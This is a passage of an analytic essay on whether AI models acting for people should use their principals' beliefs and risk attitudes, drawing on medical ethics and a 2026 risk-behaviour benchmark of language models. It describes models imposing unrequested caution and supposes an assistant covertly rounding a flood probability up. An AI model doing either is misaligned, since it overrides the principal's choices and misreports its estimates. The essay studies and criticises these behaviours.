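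Larger stakes strengthen the case for stepping in, but they also make the assistant's own errors more harmful. The principal with ρ = 4 believes the chance of a flood is 2.4% and refuses cover at $6,000. If the assistant buys it anyway and 2.4% is the better estimate, it has spent $6,000 of the principal's money on something they value at about $5,000 and had expressly refused. High stakes are a good reason for the assistant to try harder to reach the principal and to check its 5% estimate against a second source, but they aren't evidence of whose estimate is better.

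A request for approval also has to give the principal a real chance to think. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The car alerted the woman supervising it 0.2 seconds before the impact, and prosecutors charged only her. They warn that developers of AI agents may be tempted to avoid liability in a similar way, by having users approve plans at the last second. In their view, approval counts as endorsement only if the user has the details and enough attention to take them in. A message sent at 11:58 p.m. asking the principal to confirm that they don't want flood cover before a midnight deadline would not meet that standard.

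### Whose attitude to risk the assistant should use

Once the assistant has settled on a probability, it still has to decide how much risk to accept. Doctors face the same question. It is widely agreed that they should defer to patients about how good or bad the possible outcomes are. The philosopher Nicholas Makins (2023) argues in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* that they should also defer to patients' attitudes to risk.

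In his example, a patient has one of two invented diseases: examplitis, which is mostly harmless, or caseopathy, which is severe and disabling. A treatment cures caseopathy but does nothing for examplitis, and it has unpleasant side effects for everyone. Withholding it leads to the best outcome or the worst, depending on the disease, while giving it guarantees a middling one.

Suppose the patient values full health at 100, the side effects alone at 70 and untreated caseopathy at 0, and the doctor puts the chance of caseopathy at 20%. Withholding the treatment has an expected utility of 80, which is more than 70, so a risk-neutral patient should go without it. A patient who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² values withholding at 0.8² × 100 = 64, which is less than 70, and should have the treatment. A doctor who defers to each patient's attitude to risk uses the same 20% for both and treats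 only the cautious one.

Makins gives two arguments. The first is that a doctor who has to choose for a patient can still respect the patient's autonomy by trying to make the choice the patient would make, which depends partly on how the patient feels about risk. The second is based on the doctor's duty to benefit the patient. People's preferences either make up their well-being or are good evidence of it, and Makins sees no reason to treat preferences about risk differently from preferences about outcomes.

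The autonomy argument may undermine the case for correcting a patient's beliefs. The choice a patient would make depends partly on those beliefs, so a doctor who tries to reproduce it should apparently copy the patient's mistakes about the odds too. The argument from benefit avoids this, because a preference that comes from a false belief about a treatment is poor evidence of what is good for the patient. Someone who relies on autonomy has to explain why a patient has authority over how much risk to take but not over how likely a disease is. A plausible reason is that the question about the disease has a correct answer, which the doctor is better placed to find.

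Makins considers two objections to his own view. The first is that if Buchak is right that a risk attitude is neither a belief nor a desire, it may be more like a habit of making lists or agonising over decisions, which nobody expects a doctor to imitate. The second is that it seems wrong for a doctor to copy the risk attitude of someone who always makes the safe choice about their health but wishes they didn't, or of a habitual gambler who would rather be more careful.

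Makins therefore refines the view to say that doctors should defer to the attitude that patients would endorse on reflection, which he calls a higher-order attitude because it is an attitude towards another attitude. This deals with the case of the reluctant gambler. It also answers the objection based on Buchak's theory, because people can have desires about their risk attitudes even if the attitudes themselves aren't desires. He supports the refined view with accounts of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or change them, and with Railton's account of what is good for a person.

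Several commentators have questioned the refinement. Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, distinguishes patients who endorse their risk attitude from patients who wish they had a different one. She accepts that doctors may have reason to defer to an endorsed attitude, but is less sure about one a patient merely wishes for. Her doubt seems reasonable. A timid patient who would like to be bolder hasn't asked to be treated as though she already were, and she might well refuse a risky operation if her doctor described it to her.

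Such attitudes are also hard to identify, as the title of *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* (2023) suggests. A choice may show how cautious someone is, but not whether they approve of their caution. Counting only considered attitudes could also make it easier to overrule people, because a doctor could then set aside the ordinary preferences of anyone who has never thought about the matter, which probably includes most patients. It is unclear why reflection should stop after one step, since a person can wish to be bolder and disapprove of that wish.

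Other critics think Makins defers too much. *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) argues that medicine isn't purely about satisfying patients' preferences and that an objective measure of health could count against those preferences. On this view, a patient's preferences should guide the doctor's decisions, but the doctor shouldn't try to decide as if they were the patient.

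*Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) notes that doctors in the United Kingdom must involve patients in decisions and get their consent before treating them. The decisions doctors make alone are mostly about which reasonable options to offer. An assistant has the same power when it draws up a shortlist. If it leaves out the $4,000 policy because it thinks the principal overestimates the risk, it has corrected them without telling them, even though they make the final choice.

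Makins replied in *Defending deference* (2023), which discusses whether his view goes too far or not far enough and how anyone could put it into practice. He says that a theory tying well-being or autonomy closely to people's actual preferences has to deal with preferences that seem obviously bad for them. But the further a theory moves from actual preferences, the more room it gives a doctor to overrule the patient. His original article had pointed to methods that financial planners, management consultants and governments already use to measure attitudes to risk. Those methods mostly measure the attitude a person has, so they wouldn't show whether the person endorses it.

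### Agreeing to correction in advance

A principal can avoid much of this uncertainty by telling the assistant beforehand how to decide. For example, they might tell it to use the official flood estimate for any insurance decision under $5,000, to report each decision the same day, and to ask first about anything larger. If the assistant then turns down a $4,000 policy, it is following an instruction. The instruction should name the source of the probabilities, because "the best available estimate" lets the assistant choose between hydrologists who disagree.

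Advance directives in medicine are a similar arrangement. They let people say what care they want if they lose the capacity to decide, and Makins notes that they carry significant legal weight even when the preferences in them seem unwise. Flood insurance is different because the principal is usually still competent when the decision comes up and may have changed their mind.

Suppose a homeowner knows that heavy rain makes them panic. In January they tell the assistant, "Use the flood maps, whatever I say during a storm." In June, during a storm, they tell it to buy the $4,000 policy. The January instruction expresses the kind of higher-order attitude that Makins wants doctors to respect, but it conflicts with what the person wants now, which is the kind of case Kelley doubts. The assistant could remind them of the January instruction and wait an hour. If they still want the policy, obeying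 seems better, because they have been reminded and a mistake would cost them about $1,500 on average. The case for refusing to buy it would be stronger if they had asked for a longer delay or if much more money were at stake.

### Copying the user or setting limits

Clatterbuck and colleagues ask where an AI agent's attitude to risk should come from. They give the example of two diners, Nate and Kate. Both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An AI system that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't book correctly for both.

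One option, called a proxy agent, represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude. The other is an off-the-shelf tool, whose developer fixes its risk attitude or keeps it within limits. Users of a tool still have some control because they can choose between versions with known track records, much as American employees choose between cautious and aggressive retirement funds. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in its user's name has more reason to act as a proxy.

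Whether an assistant should act on its own probabilities depends partly on why a person's risk attitude matters. Suppose an adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing they value if caution was only their strategy for getting money, but if they care about the risk itself, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that people might prefer an AI that doesn't match their risk attitude if that attitude rests on errors in reasoning. A proxy that learns from a homeowner's choices may copy such errors, including mistaken odds.

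A developer's limits have a separate justification. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, argue that developers share responsibility for what their agents do and owe users a duty of care. A developer might therefore refuse to offer an investment agent that puts everything into lottery tickets, even to a user who wants one. The limit could also be stricter for larger sums.

The right default is harder to determine for a user whose risk attitude is unknown. Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude within reason. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts losses as harms but overlooks missed gains. They reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab in which a hypothetical $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss was 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44%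 in the aggressive one. A cautious default could also lead an assistant in the flood example to correct the risk-neutral principal's belief to 5% but still buy the $4,000 policy, because it wrongly assumed that the principal was cautious.

Proxies also need good information about their users, and Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that choices between hypothetical lotteries can supply it. People take more risks in hypothetical choices than when they stand to win real money. Different methods of measuring risk preferences often give different results for the same person, and even differ on which of two people is more cautious. Ellis and Huang successfully predicted lottery choices from earlier ones, but that doesn't remove this doubt, because the new choices were of the same kind as the old.

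Simply asking people how willing they are to take risks in general seems to work better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, the answers predicted what people did in experiments with real payoffs. Answers about separate areas of life, such as health, driving and money, correlated with each other at about 0.5, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into five broad classes by their answer on a scale from 0 to 10, then adjusting for each area of life as the agent learns more. In their example, the most cautious users arrive six hours early for an international flight and the boldest arrive one hour early. They predict this may work better than learning each user's attitude from scratch, but haven't tested it.

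The scale doesn't separate attitudes from beliefs. Someone may arrive at the airport six hours early because they hate to risk missing a flight, or because they think the security queue takes four hours. If a principal answers 2 out of 10 because they overestimate danger in general, an assistant that corrects the flood estimate to 5% but still classes them as cautious has removed only part of the mistake. The assistant could check for this by asking questions that state the odds.

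### The assistant's own attitude to risk

Makins cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk, rather than their patients', affected the treatment. AI systems can have similar tendencies, and *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured them in nine language models.

In one experiment, each model chose between a sure number of tokens and a 50–50 gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The researchers varied the sure number to find where the model switched. A switching point of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral on their scale, and a lower one means more caution. Sometimes the prompt said the tokens were for the model itself, and sometimes it asked the model to choose for a person by estimating that person's preferences. The results for four of the models follow.

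| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 |

A principal who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Kimi K3 could therefore get more cautious decisions even though neither their values nor the odds had changed. The wording of the question can also affect the decision. Changing which option came first moved Opus 5's switching point by almost a whole token but had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

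Caution also rose with the stakes. For gambles worth $10 on average, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average value to avoid the risk, and for gambles worth $10 million they gave up about 15%. Somebody who tries out an assistant with $1,000 and then hands it their life savings may find it more cautious. This may suit some principals, but they should know about it beforehand.

An assistant's caution is harder to spot when it can be mistaken for better information. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between two funds for a teachers' pension scheme. In one version, one fund returned a certain 6% a year for ten years, and the other had an even chance of returning either 12% or 2% a year throughout. Opus 5 calculated that each dollar would grow to $1.79 in the safe fund and to $2.16 on average in the risky one. It still recommended the safe fund, citing the scheme's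 fixed obligations, the difficulty of recovering from a shortfall and the duties of a trustee.

Each of those points may be correct, and a trustee might agree with all of them. But none of them was in the prompt, and the other models mostly chose by average return on questions of this kind. An assistant can express an attitude to risk through which extra considerations it raises and how much weight it gives them, even if everything it says is true. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. Their gambles also all had even odds, so the results may not carry over to a 5% chance of a flood.

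The same thing could happen with a probability. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of a flood, but a cautious assistant rounds it up to 6% when telling its risk-neutral principal. Cover at $2,800 then seems worth buying, because it appears to be worth $3,000 when it is worth $2,500. The principal accepts the figure as expert knowledge and can't see that part of it is the assistant's own caution.

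An assistant can reduce this danger by giving the probability and its source separately from any margin it has added for safety. A developer could also test for hidden caution by asking the assistant for the chance of a flood on behalf of two clients: a homeowner who loses money if the river floods, and a firm that has bought pumps to hire out and loses money if it doesn't. The evidence about the river is the same for both, so if the assistant gives the homeowner a higher figure, it is mixing an attitude to risk into its estimate.
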